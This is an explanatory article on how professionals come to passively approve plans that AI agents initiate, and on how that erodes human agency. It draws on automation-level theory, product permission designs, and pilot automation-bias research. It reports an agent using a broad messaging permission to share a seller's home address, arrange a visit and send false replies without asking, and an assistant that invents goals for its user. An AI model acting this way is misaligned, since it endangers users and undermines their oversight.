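# Passive human approval of AI-initiated plans and the erosion of human agency in professional life

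## What is passive approval of a plan that an AI assistant starts?

Passive approval means accepting a proposal without the checking or weighing that could have led to a different answer. People have long approved colleagues' suggestions and unread contracts this way. The issue now arises with AI because some of the newest assistants propose what a professional should do next without waiting for instructions, prepare the work, and ask only for permission to carry it out.

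Ruth, an invented account manager, looks after forty clients for a packaging supplier. In September she connected an AI assistant to her email, calendar and the company's customer records, and told it she wanted to keep all forty accounts. Since then it has shown her a plan for the week every Monday at half past eight. This Monday's plan covers fourteen clients. It proposes phoning five, emailing eight, with the drafts attached, and emailing an offer of 4% off to the last, a bakery chain whose contract ends in March. Each item has its own button, and a large button at the top approves everything. Ruth scans the list, corrects a misspelt surname, presses the large button and goes to her nine o'clock meeting. She has not thought about the twenty-six clients missing from the list.

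Ruth's assistant is an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools such as email, a calendar or a browser to carry out several steps towards a goal. A chatbot helps with the wording of an email, while an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it, according to the Associated Press in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (ABC News, 2026).

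A plan is a set of actions, ordered and timed to reach a goal. Whoever first proposes a course of action initiates it, so an AI-initiated plan is one that the assistant proposes without being asked. Ruth's Monday plan is AI-initiated because, although she stated a goal in September, she never asked for a weekly schedule or for a call to any particular client. If she had asked for "a plan every Monday", the request would have been hers, but the assistant would still have chosen the fourteen clients. For this reason, it is usually clearer to ask who initiated each item in a plan.

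Approval is permission from a person who could have refused, and how quickly they give it is a poor guide to whether it was passive. Ruth may need only two seconds to approve an email to a client she spoke to on Friday, because she knows what he needs and would have noticed if the draft was wrong. She may also spend twenty minutes polishing eight drafts without asking whether those were the right eight clients to write to. In that case she has checked the writing but passively accepted the choice of clients. Her approval is passive if she would have given the same answer to a bad item, and a log of clicks doesn't show whether she would have.

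### Four forms of approval

The most familiar form is approval of a single action. Anthropic's browser extension for its model Claude labels this choice "Allow this action", and the user must approve the next action on the same site separately. Grok Bot, an agent from xAI, shows a card with the proposed operation and its inputs, which users are instructed to review for target, scope and values before they approve.

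Ruth can approve the whole plan with the large button, which saves her thirteen clicks. But she can also approve a weak item along with the good ones, because she has to open the plan to reject only the bakery discount.

A standing permission is one approval that covers all later actions of the same kind. Anthropic offers "Always allow actions on this site", and xAI has an "Always allow" button that can save a matching rule. If Ruth lets her assistant confirm meeting times from now on, she has used her judgement once, about a class of cases, and her approval will also cover cases she did not foresee.

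Silence can also count as consent, as when the assistant announces that the emails will go out at noon unless Ruth objects. Active and passive approval are hardest to tell apart in this case, because the record looks the same whether Ruth read the plan and was content with it or was stuck on a train without a signal. Designers can instead treat silence as refusal. When Grok Bot is working on something that started without the user, such as a scheduled routine, its request for approval expires after about ten minutes and the action does not run. According to xAI, though, the expired request may offer an option to always allow the action in future, so a user who missed the request can later be invited to give standing permission.

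### The scale of automation

Engineers described such arrangements long before AI agents existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, sets out ten levels at which a person and a computer can divide a job. The table applies these levels to the bakery chain's renewal.

| Level | Division of the job | In Ruth's case |
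|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does all the planning and deciding | Ruth decides to write, and drafts the email |
| 2 | The computer helps to find the options | The assistant lists ways to approach the renewal |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option | It recommends the discount |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | It settles on a discount email, which Ruth sends or drops |
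| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | It sends the email after Ruth presses the button |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | It sends the email at noon unless Ruth cancels |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | It sends the email and tells Ruth |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports it if the person asks | Ruth learns of the email if she asks |
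| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to report | Ruth learns of the email if the assistant rates it worth mentioning |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job | The assistant decides whether to approach the bakery at all |

Level 5 is management by consent, in which a machine acts only after a person approves. Level 6 is management by exception, in which a machine acts unless a person stops it, so silence that counts as consent belongs there. A yes to one email and a yes to the whole Monday plan both belong at level 5, even though the second covers fourteen decisions, because the scale doesn't measure how much a single approval covers. When Ruth gives a standing permission, she approves once, at level 5, and the actions it covers then run at level 7, 8 or 9, depending on what the assistant reports.

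This scale barely covers who initiates a job. For an undersea vehicle, the operator's mission determines which jobs are worth doing, and the levels describe how to get them done. The computer chooses whether to do a job only at level 10, where the person has no say. In Ruth's Monday plan, the assistant picks the jobs, as at level 10, but then waits for her approval, as at level 5. Calling this level 5 would be accurate, but it would leave out the fact that Ruth raised none of the fourteen items.

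In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later applied the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can then be highly automated in gathering information but much less so in carrying out decisions, and the makers of current agents have set them up roughly this way.

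### How Muse and Dots ask for permission

Two widely publicised agents of this kind launched in September 2026: Meta's Muse on September 8 and OpenAI's Dots on September 29. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user leaves. As Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026) noted, Muse is free to start and is aimed at consumers and small businesses, while Dots start at $100 a month and are aimed at professionals and teams.

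Meta (2026) describes a process that begins when a user shares a goal. Muse helps turn the goal into a plan, then advances the work on its own, filling out forms or negotiating if necessary. It returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before it sends an email or buys something. Muse also remembers details that the user mentioned once and makes unprompted suggestions, such as a menu for a dinner party.

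A separate agent called Sentinel must clear anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. SiliconANGLE reported that Sentinel checks for an existing policy that already authorises the action, so standing permissions settle many of its decisions. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, and can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. Meta's announcement leaves open whether someone who has granted the right to send is still asked before each message.

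Axios reported that Meta's executives worry that people who must approve every small action may start to approve reflexively, which can undermine safety. Muse therefore asks for approval of more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has authorised them before. The drawback is that more actions run at level 7 or above, under permissions whose scope the user may have misjudged. After reports about a Marketplace interaction involving Muse, Tom's Guide reminded readers that such an agent's convenience depends heavily on exactly what they have authorised it to do.

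Dots follow a similar pattern with different rules. Users give them goals and define what they can do on their own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI also advertises their initiative as the main attraction. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* quotes OpenAI's promise of finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask", with the example of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice, asked for approval and sent it, which makes this an AI-initiated plan under management by consent.

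OpenAI calls the unprompted part "proactive research". According to the help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot doing this research can read the connected sources that the user permits and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser or computer. Users cannot lift these limits. The ordinary rules apply to whatever follows from the research. Dots start with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and users can add Custom Rules that allow an action, require approval for it or forbid it, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 发布 dots 智能助理* (2026). The settings for individual apps include "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", according to OpenAI's help pages. Users must still change passwords themselves.

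Other makers set similar limits on what an AI can do without asking. Open WebUI's *Approvals, plan mode, and review*, the manual for a chat interface, describes three modes. The AI asks before every tool call in the first and never asks in the second. In the "everyday setting" between them, it reads and searches freely but asks before it writes or runs a command. Grok Bot's Auto Review, which is on by default, either lets each action run or has the Bot ask first. If a user switches it off, the Bot acts without checking, as xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains.

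Letting the assistant read freely but restricting its actions protects Ruth's clients from an unwanted email. It does less to protect her initiative, because the assistant picks the fourteen clients while it reads, before it asks for her approval.

One user can also be at several levels at once. OpenAI's customer story *How Intentful uses dots to make more time for growth* describes Marina Petrova, who runs a small marketing company and has named her dot Aria. Petrova reviews all outgoing email, which is level 5. When a colleague added two slides to a conference presentation, Aria updated the speaker notes unasked and told Petrova, which is level 7. Petrova once saw a participant's request for access to a training file, checked with Aria, and learned that it had already shared the file, which looks like level 8. OpenAI chose this customer to advertise the product, so her case illustrates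 what a dot can do but isn't evidence of how carefully most people review its work.

### Whose goal the plan serves

Ruth's fourteen items all serve a goal that she set, which is to keep her forty accounts. The next Monday's plan might also include introductions to three hospital groups, with a note that medical packaging would offer her a better career than food. Ruth never mentioned changing careers, so the assistant has now chosen the goal as well as the steps. If she approves the introductions, she starts to take on that goal, whereas approving the bakery discount only means accepting a step toward her own.

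The distinction is harder to draw when the user's stated goal is very broad. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has written that everyone's agent will work to "improve your relationships, health, career, finances" and more, as ABC News reported. If Ruth has told her assistant to improve her career, a move into medical packaging nominally serves a goal she set. A better test is whether she had a standard for success before the proposal arrived. She had one for the forty accounts, since she can count them in December, but the standard for the move into medical packaging comes with the proposal.

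As their makers describe them, Muse and Dots mostly pursue goals that the user sets. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*, users set goals and boundaries, and the dot works out what happens next. Nearly all measurements of how people check AI proposals also concern goals that the person set. Claims about plans like the hospital introductions, where the person didn't set the goal, therefore have to rest on argument and on extrapolation from those measurements.

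### Agency, autonomy and job discretion

People often use the word "autonomy" for three different things that Ruth could lose. Agency is the capacity to shape one's future through one's own deliberate action. Autonomy, in the narrower sense, is governing one's actions by one's own goals and values, though philosophers disagree about what makes a value one's own. Job discretion is the freedom an employer gives a worker to choose what to do, and when and how to do it.

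They can move in different directions within a month. Last year Ruth spent her weeks answering whichever client complained loudest. She wanted to win back three lapsed customers but never got round to it. This October she decides to go after them, the assistant does the background reading and first drafts, and two of the customers return. Her agency has grown because an aim she formed herself now has more effect.

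Meanwhile, the assistant ranks Ruth's current clients by contract value. If asked, Ruth would say she owes the most to a few small family firms that stayed with her through a bad year. In the Monday plans, those firms slip down the list and then off it, and she stops calling them. She approved every plan, but her weeks now follow a priority that she does not hold and never considered, so her autonomy has fallen. Her job discretion is the same because her manager still lets her choose whom to call, and a survey about freedom at work would show no change.

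Discretion can also fall while autonomy rises. Suppose Ruth notices what has happened and persuades her manager to require a monthly call to every client. She has less freedom to choose whom to call, but the family firms are back in her calendar because she wanted them there.

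## How does the initiative pass from the person to the assistant?

Ruth handed the planning of her working week to the assistant gradually, not in a single decision. In September she still began each Monday by writing a list of clients she was worried about, then checked the assistant's plan in case she had missed anyone. By November she had stopped writing the list. Nobody had told her to stop, and she couldn't say which week it happened.

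### Deciding what counts as a task

Something has to turn an event into a task before anyone can plan it. Ruth's assistant does this from the company's records, creating a task when a contract nears its end, an email has gone three days without an answer, or a client's orders drop. Ruth also notices things that never reach the records, such as a purchasing manager who sounded flat on the phone. These become tasks only if she types them in, and she tends not to on a Monday with fourteen items already waiting.

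This is often useful. Meta gives the example of a recipe video saved on Instagram, which Muse can turn into a grocery list. The user only saved the video, and Muse suggested the shopping. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* describes less welcome cases from more than two dozen internal Meta posts that Reuters reviewed. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she did not remember connecting. Other staff received career advice they had not sought. A colleague found that Muse had access to notifications on Android phones by default, but a Meta spokesman called the cases isolated and said Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Under either account, Muse turned a private message into a task the employee had not set herself.

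At this stage, Ruth sees and deletes any pointless task the assistant raises, but nothing shows her when it has failed to raise a necessary one.

### Drafting one plan

The assistant drafts one email offering the bakery chain 4% off, rather than giving Ruth three ways to approach the chain, because three would take her longer to read. Ruth now wonders whether 4% is the right discount. Without the draft, she might have proposed a two-year contract at the old price, or phoned to ask whether the bakery was unhappy about something.

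Psychologists call the influence of a first number on later estimates anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987) found the same effect among professionals. Estate agents inspected a house and read information packs that differed only in the asking price, and those who saw a higher price valued the house more highly.

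Ruth's position with the bakery discount is close to the estate agents', since she too is an experienced person adjusting a number that somebody else put down first. Moving towards the assistant's figure can be sensible, unlike moving towards the wheel's, because an assistant that has read every past renewal may have useful information about discounts. Extending this from a number to a list of clients is only an analogy, because there is no scale along which Ruth could adjust from these fourteen clients to the right fourteen. But she does seem to edit the list in a similar way, dropping one name or correcting another without going back to the forty accounts and choosing again.

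### Making approval cheaper than revision

Approving the whole plan takes Ruth one press. To replace a phone call with a visit to one of the small family firms, she has to open the plan, remove the call, find the client, describe the visit and wait while the assistant rearranges the rest. If that takes four minutes and her time is worth $75 an hour, the change costs her $5. She will sensibly leave alone any item less than $5 worse than her own choice. One such item hardly matters, but there are fourteen of them, and if the assistant ranks clients by contract value, they will all tend to favor clients with larger contracts.

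The nearest evidence comes from research on defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. They compared opt-out arrangements, where an option applies unless the person declines it, with opt-in arrangements, where the person has to ask for it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely across the 58 datasets, with 46 clearly positive, ten statistically indistinguishable from zero, and two showing the opposite effect.

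Opt-in corresponds closely to management by consent, and opt-out to management by exception. The finding therefore applies most directly when silence counts as consent. It applies less well to the Monday plan, because nothing goes out unless Ruth acts. Still, the assistant has in effect ticked fourteen clients and left twenty-six unticked, and Ruth can accept that selection with a single press.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked at why some defaults work better than others. People may take a default as advice from whoever set it (endorsement), feel that they already have it (endowment), or find it easier to accept (ease). Defaults that worked through endorsement or endowment had larger effects. An assistant's plan is explicit advice, and once the assistant has pencilled the calls into Ruth's calendar, removing one feels like cancelling an appointment. If those two mechanisms matter most,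 giving Ruth a reject button as big as the approve button would help less than its designer might hope. This inference is tentative because the studies also differed in many other ways.

The 27-point figure is also not a forecast for Ruth. The research covers choices such as organ donation and retirement saving, which most people rarely face and which contain no mistakes to catch. Ruth sees a new plan every week, and each one might contain a mistake.

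### When checking stops paying

Repetition gives her a further reason to approve. Suppose Ruth checks a plan only if the check is worth her time. Let p be the chance, as she sees it, that the plan contains a flaw, d the chance that checking would find the flaw, L the loss if the flawed plan goes ahead, and c the cost of checking. On average a check saves her p × d × L, so she checks while

p × d × L > c

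Say that a flawed plan would lose her an order worth $2,000 in profit, that she would find half of all flaws, and that a check takes twenty minutes, or $25 of her time. These three numbers can stay the same from week to week while p falls. On the first Monday she has no idea how reliable the assistant is, so she treats every flaw rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true rate were r, the chance of n sound plans in a row would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Weighting each possible rate by that chance and taking the average gives

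p = 1 / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it makes the value of a check shrink quickly.

| Plans so far without a noticed flaw (n) | Expected chance of a flaw (p) | Average saving from a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $500 |
| 8 | 1/10 | $100 |
| 18 | 1/20 | $50 |
| 37 | 1/39 | $25.64 |
| 38 | 1/40 | $25 |
| 98 | 1/100 | $10 |

At n = 38, checking no longer saves more than it costs. With one plan a week from the middle of September, Ruth reaches that point at the end of May. If she counts items instead of plans, and the loss and the cost of checking shrink in the same proportion, the threshold is still 38 and she passes it in the third week.

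If the assistant really makes one mistake in a hundred plans, a $25 check saves only $10 on average, so Ruth is right to skip it and isn't being lazy. The formula describes what a careful person would do. Finding out what people actually do requires other evidence, such as experiments with pilots or approval rates in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

A careful person should still distrust the count, because n is the number of plans in which Ruth *noticed* no flaw, and by assumption she misses half of them. Allowing for this, the chance of n plans without a noticed flaw is (1 − dr)ⁿ. After the first few weeks, the same averaging gives very nearly

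p = 1 / (d × (n + 2))

With d = 0.5, she should put the chance of a flaw at 1/20 after 38 clean-looking plans. A check is then still worth $50, and checking remains worthwhile until n = 78.

The count becomes even less reliable once Ruth stops checking the plans. She then learns of a flaw only if she hears about the damage, as when an angry client rings up. She won't hear from a client who quietly orders less next year. If she counts her next sixty unread plans as good, n reaches 98 and she puts the chance of a flaw at 1/100, though she has learned almost nothing since May. She is also treating all plans as alike, when thirty-eight weeks of polite emails are poor evidence about the first plan that offers somebody a large discount.

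A bigger gap in the formula is that it counts only flaws. The plans that dropped the family firms had none in the ordinary sense. The names were right, the times were convenient and the drafts read well. But the plans prioritized contract value, which may suit her employer's revenue target better than her own sense of whom she owes a call. Such a plan adds nothing to p, so the formula gives no reason to look at it.

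Ruth could decide to count "serves the wrong priority" as a flaw, but then d would be close to zero, because she checks what is on the page and the family firms aren't on it. To notice that they were missing, she would need something to compare the plan with, such as the handwritten list she gave up in the autumn.

### Granting standing permissions

In October, after the assistant has asked several times whether it may confirm a meeting, Ruth presses "always allow". As with Muse's Sentinel, the assistant no longer asks once a permission is on file. Each standing permission saves an interruption, but it also removes a chance for the user to learn what the assistant is about to do.

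In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online from Toronto, discovered how much such a permission can allow. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that he let Muse handle sales on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. One item was a computer keyboard he had listed for CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. Separately, when Muse asked whether it could message Marketplace buyers once or always, he chose "Allow Always".

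Each choice makes sense alone, since a buyer who collects an item needs an address, and a seller who has to approve every answer to "is this still available?" gets little out of an agent. Together they let Muse accept an offer, give a stranger the address and agree to an evening visit without Robb's knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reconstructed the evening from a message that Muse later sent to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and wrote several times. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. According to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026), from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account and only then told Robb.

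Robb and Meta disagreed about what he had authorised. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote that when Meta had investigated similar reports, Muse had been following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was there. He then went through the records with Meta and learned that "Allow Always" covered a reply template containing the address. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reported that Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb accepts that the permission covered the messages, but says he expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or sending anyone to his building.

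Both of them can be right, because the permission covered a channel, Marketplace messages, while Robb was thinking about consequences. On Marketplace, answering a question, giving out an address and closing a deal are all done by message. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, a post for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or to commit its user to a meeting.

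Robb complained that Muse had agreed to a lowball offer, but NDTV Profit noted that neither his account nor his screenshots explain how that happened. Meta acknowledged an error with another item, for which Muse apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. A broad permission may therefore not explain everything that went wrong.

Robb had himself decided to sell his belongings, so the case shows an agent taking over the steps but not the aim. The same thing could easily happen to Ruth at work. Suppose she has given her assistant two standing permissions, one to confirm meetings and one to send price lists to existing clients who ask. The bakery's buyer asks to go through next year's prices on Thursday. The assistant confirms the meeting and attaches the price list, and Ruth has opened a price negotiation she meant to put off until February.

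She thought about each permission when she gave it, but she didn't think about the two together, and ten permissions make 45 pairs. According to Robb, Meta intends to make its Marketplace prompt clearer, which should help people understand one permission at a time. Robb also told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first, a rule he thought of only after the visit.

### Treating approvals as preferences

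Meta advertises that Muse learns from conversations and gets "sharper along the way". Ruth's assistant also learns, partly from what she approves. By December its records show a dozen plans without the family firms, all approved. That could mean that Ruth prefers large accounts, or that she never noticed the family firms were missing. If the assistant's software counts her approvals as a preference, the next plan will favour large accounts a little more. Ruth will approve that one too, adding to the evidence for a preference she may not have.

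She could break the circle by correcting the record, if she recognises that it is wrong. The December plan might open with "You prefer to concentrate on your largest accounts" and a request to confirm. Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose, suggests that she might well say yes and explain why she prefers this.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain the choice with the picture in front of them. On some trials, the researchers used a card trick to show participants the face they had turned down. The group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) explains that a second card with the other face was hidden behind the one on show. Participants failed to notice even conspicuous swaps, and gave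 reasons for choices they had never made.

Those reasons were as emotional, detailed and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices, according to the British Psychological Society. Johansson told the society that follow-up interviews had confirmed the effect, so participants had not simply noticed something odd and been too embarrassed to mention it.

A choice between two faces is easy to lose track of. Nothing depended on the answer, and an independent group had judged the photographs equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. But the effect also appears when the options are easier to tell apart. In a later experiment with jam and tea, tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The effect may also occur when the stakes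 are high. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a criminal case in which a miscommunication over an eyewitness's identification came to light only two years later, on appeal, when the defendant's solicitor reviewed the tapes.

Approving a plan differs from these experiments in one important way, because nothing is swapped and Ruth gets exactly the plan she approved. The experiments still suggest that if she can fluently explain her approval to her manager, this is weak evidence that she weighed the plan beforehand. The line about her largest accounts is much closer to the experiments, because there the assistant attributes to her a choice she never made.

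The same kind of inference can produce new goals. Suppose Ruth quickly approves three emails to the one hospital on her books, and the assistant infers from her speed that she is interested in medical packaging. It then adds introductions to hospital groups to a Monday plan and remarks that she has seemed keen on the field. None of the experiments on defaults, anchoring or choice blindness described here gave people a goal that a machine had chosen for them, so we can only guess how Ruth would respond. People probably guard a career more closely than a preference for a face or a jam. But she would read the remark as a fact about herself, and to reject it she would have to remember that she approved those three emails quickly because they were short.

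## What did research on pilots and operators find about people who approve machine plans?

Ruth's arithmetic shows when a careful person would stop checking. Real people might stop much earlier, or keep checking and approve a bad plan anyway. Psychologists began testing this in the early 1990s with volunteers in simple flight simulators, and then with airline pilots. The participants always had a clear goal, such as keeping an aircraft out of a storm, and the researchers knew which answers were good, so the results apply more directly to Ruth's forty accounts than to the hospital introductions.

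### Watching a system that usually works

In the first of these experiments, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers three jobs on a simulated flight display: steering, managing the fuel, and monitoring an automated system that detected and corrected engine faults. The volunteers did not approve the system's actions, but they had to notice when it missed a fault and step in. For some volunteers, the автоmation caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%, while for the others the share switched between those two figures every ten minutes.

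After about twenty minutes, people with constant automation had become much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation kept changing. But when watching the engines was their only job, people caught failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. Laziness or boredom is therefore a poor explanation, because watching a single display ought to be more boring than doing three jobs at once. It seems more likely that the steering and the fuel needed constant attention, which left less for a system that seemed to be running itself. Ruth reads her plan at half past eight with a full inbox and a meeting at nine, so her Monday is much more like the three-job version.

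Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied people taking a machine's advice rather than just watching it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The others had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the instruments were always right.

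The researchers counted errors of omission, in which volunteers failed to respond to a problem because the computer hadn't flagged it, and errors of commission, in which they followed the computer's recommendation although the instruments and their own training contradicted it. When the computer didn't flag a problem, volunteers using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who flew by the instruments alone. Volunteers using the computer also often followed its wrong recommendations.

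Ruth makes an error of commission if she gives the bakery 4% off when an email in her inbox shows that it would rather have a longer contract. She makes an error of omission when she doesn't ring the family firms because they aren't on the list.

### Choosing a route with or without a suggestion

The students were new to their task, and the computer advised them on one event at a time. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied a situation much closer to Ruth's in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the planning software.

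In the first version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer calculated the route's fuel use and arrival time. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. In the third, the computer already displayed a suggested route when the case opened. In all three versions, pilots had access to the same weather data and could draw their own routes.

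The table shows what the pilots chose in the first three of four cases.

| Choice | Pilot draws the route | Computer finds a route if asked | Computer suggests a route at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route, one of several good ones | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: took the faster route | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Case 3: took a poor route between two severe storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

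The second case is a good argument for suggestions. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of them never looked at the wind map, which would have shown a headwind.

In the third case, the computer suggested a bad route because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. The route passed between two large Texas thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at the start accepted it, compared with one pilot who drew the same route himself. This is weak evidence that the suggestion swayed pilots, because a difference at least this large would turn up about 30% of the time in groups of ten even if the software had no effect.

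Most of those four pilots must have considered other routes before accepting the suggested one, because nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them drew the safer western route, saw that it met moderate turbulence towards the end, and went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

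These pilots tested their own alternative strictly but accepted the computer's route by default. Their approval was passive even though it followed several minutes of real work, which is unusual. Ruth might do the same if she thought of visiting the bakery, rejected the idea because the drive takes two hours, and then sent the discount without looking for faults in the assistant's plan.

The first case suggests how drawing a route helps. A pilot drawing one had to choose each leg in turn, which meant zooming in on the point where the aircraft could turn back towards its destination. There he could see how close the shorter path ran to the storm, and six of the ten left more room in case the forecast was wrong. Most of the pilots who had the computer's route saw it whole on a map of the United States and decided it looked fine. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" too shallow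 a description, since what a pilot noticed depended on what the software led him to examine.

Ruth's handwritten list probably did something similar, since she had to think of each client before she could write down a name. But pilots who drew their own routes didn't always choose good ones. One chose the same dangerous gap, and another went so far around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than necessary.

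### Consenting to what the automation will do

Layton's pilots chose between routes, whereas Ruth mostly says yes or no. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this yes-or-no approval directly in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. In their study, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions about where, how high and how fast to fly. The automation proposed a response to each clearance, and the pilot could allow it or step in.

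Every descent contained a conflict. Either the clearance included goals that the aircraft could not meet together, or the clearance was sound but the automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time or when the fault was in how the automation would carry out the clearance.

If Ruth's plan said to hold the bakery's price and also give it a discount, those goals would conflict, and she would have a fair chance of noticing because both are on the page. But suppose she approves "remind the late payers", and the assistant then sends all of them the firm's final legal warning. The instruction was sensible, so to catch the problem she would have to predict how the assistant would carry it out, and a one-line summary gives her little information about that.

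Management by consent therefore protects her only if she understands what she is agreeing to.

### Did they really look too little?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Nobody with several tasks can watch everything at once, so even an operator who looks at each instrument exactly as often as she should will miss some faults. Researchers would have to show that she looked less often than that to call her complacent. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency" because using it blames the operator for the missed signal, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigation.

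A little arithmetic shows how far this matters. If a fault stays on the display for T seconds and the operator looks every S seconds, where S is longer than T, then

chance of catching the fault = T / S

Suppose a fault shows for 10 seconds and an operator's best schedule, given her other tasks, is to check every 40 seconds. She will catch only a quarter of the faults, even though she isn't complacent. If she checks only every 80 seconds, she will catch an eighth, and only the drop from a quarter to an eighth is due to complacency.

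Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh recorded which failures people caught but not how often they looked, so their experiment can't resolve the objection. People performed better when the automation's reliability varied, but that doesn't resolve it either, since they may have good reason to check such a machine more often.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation of this type, which was the same however reliable the automation was. They then compared this pattern with people's behavior in an earlier experiment. Participants with highly reliable, constant automation divided their attention less efficiently than they could have, which fits complacency. But they became more efficient over time, when growing trust should have made them less so. Bagheri and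 Jamieson therefore doubted that complacency explained the participants' poor monitoring.

In the most direct test, conducted in Berlin, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen worked unaided, and the other 42 had a computer aid that identified the cause. For some of them, the aid also recommended the repair steps or offered to carry them out.

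Two features of the design meet Moray and Inagaki's demand. The researchers had worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, and each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it. The researchers could therefore tell from the log whether a student had looked at enough readings. They also told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. In the main experiment, the aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once.

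While the aid was right, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, which is hard to call complacent. But when the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 ordered the wrong repair. Only one of the 14 students working unaided got the same fault wrong. Seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary reading, so complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense could explain their mistake. The other 11 had opened all the necessary readings, and those readings contradicted the aid.

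The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it worked at their normal speed. From this and a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can follow a wrong diagnosis for three reasons. They may not look at all the evidence, they may see the contradiction and side with the machine, or they may look at the evidence without taking it in.

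Moray and Inagaki were right that "complacency" was a hasty conclusion. But their standard doesn't solve most of the problem, because 11 people checked as much as anyone could ask and still approved the wrong repair.

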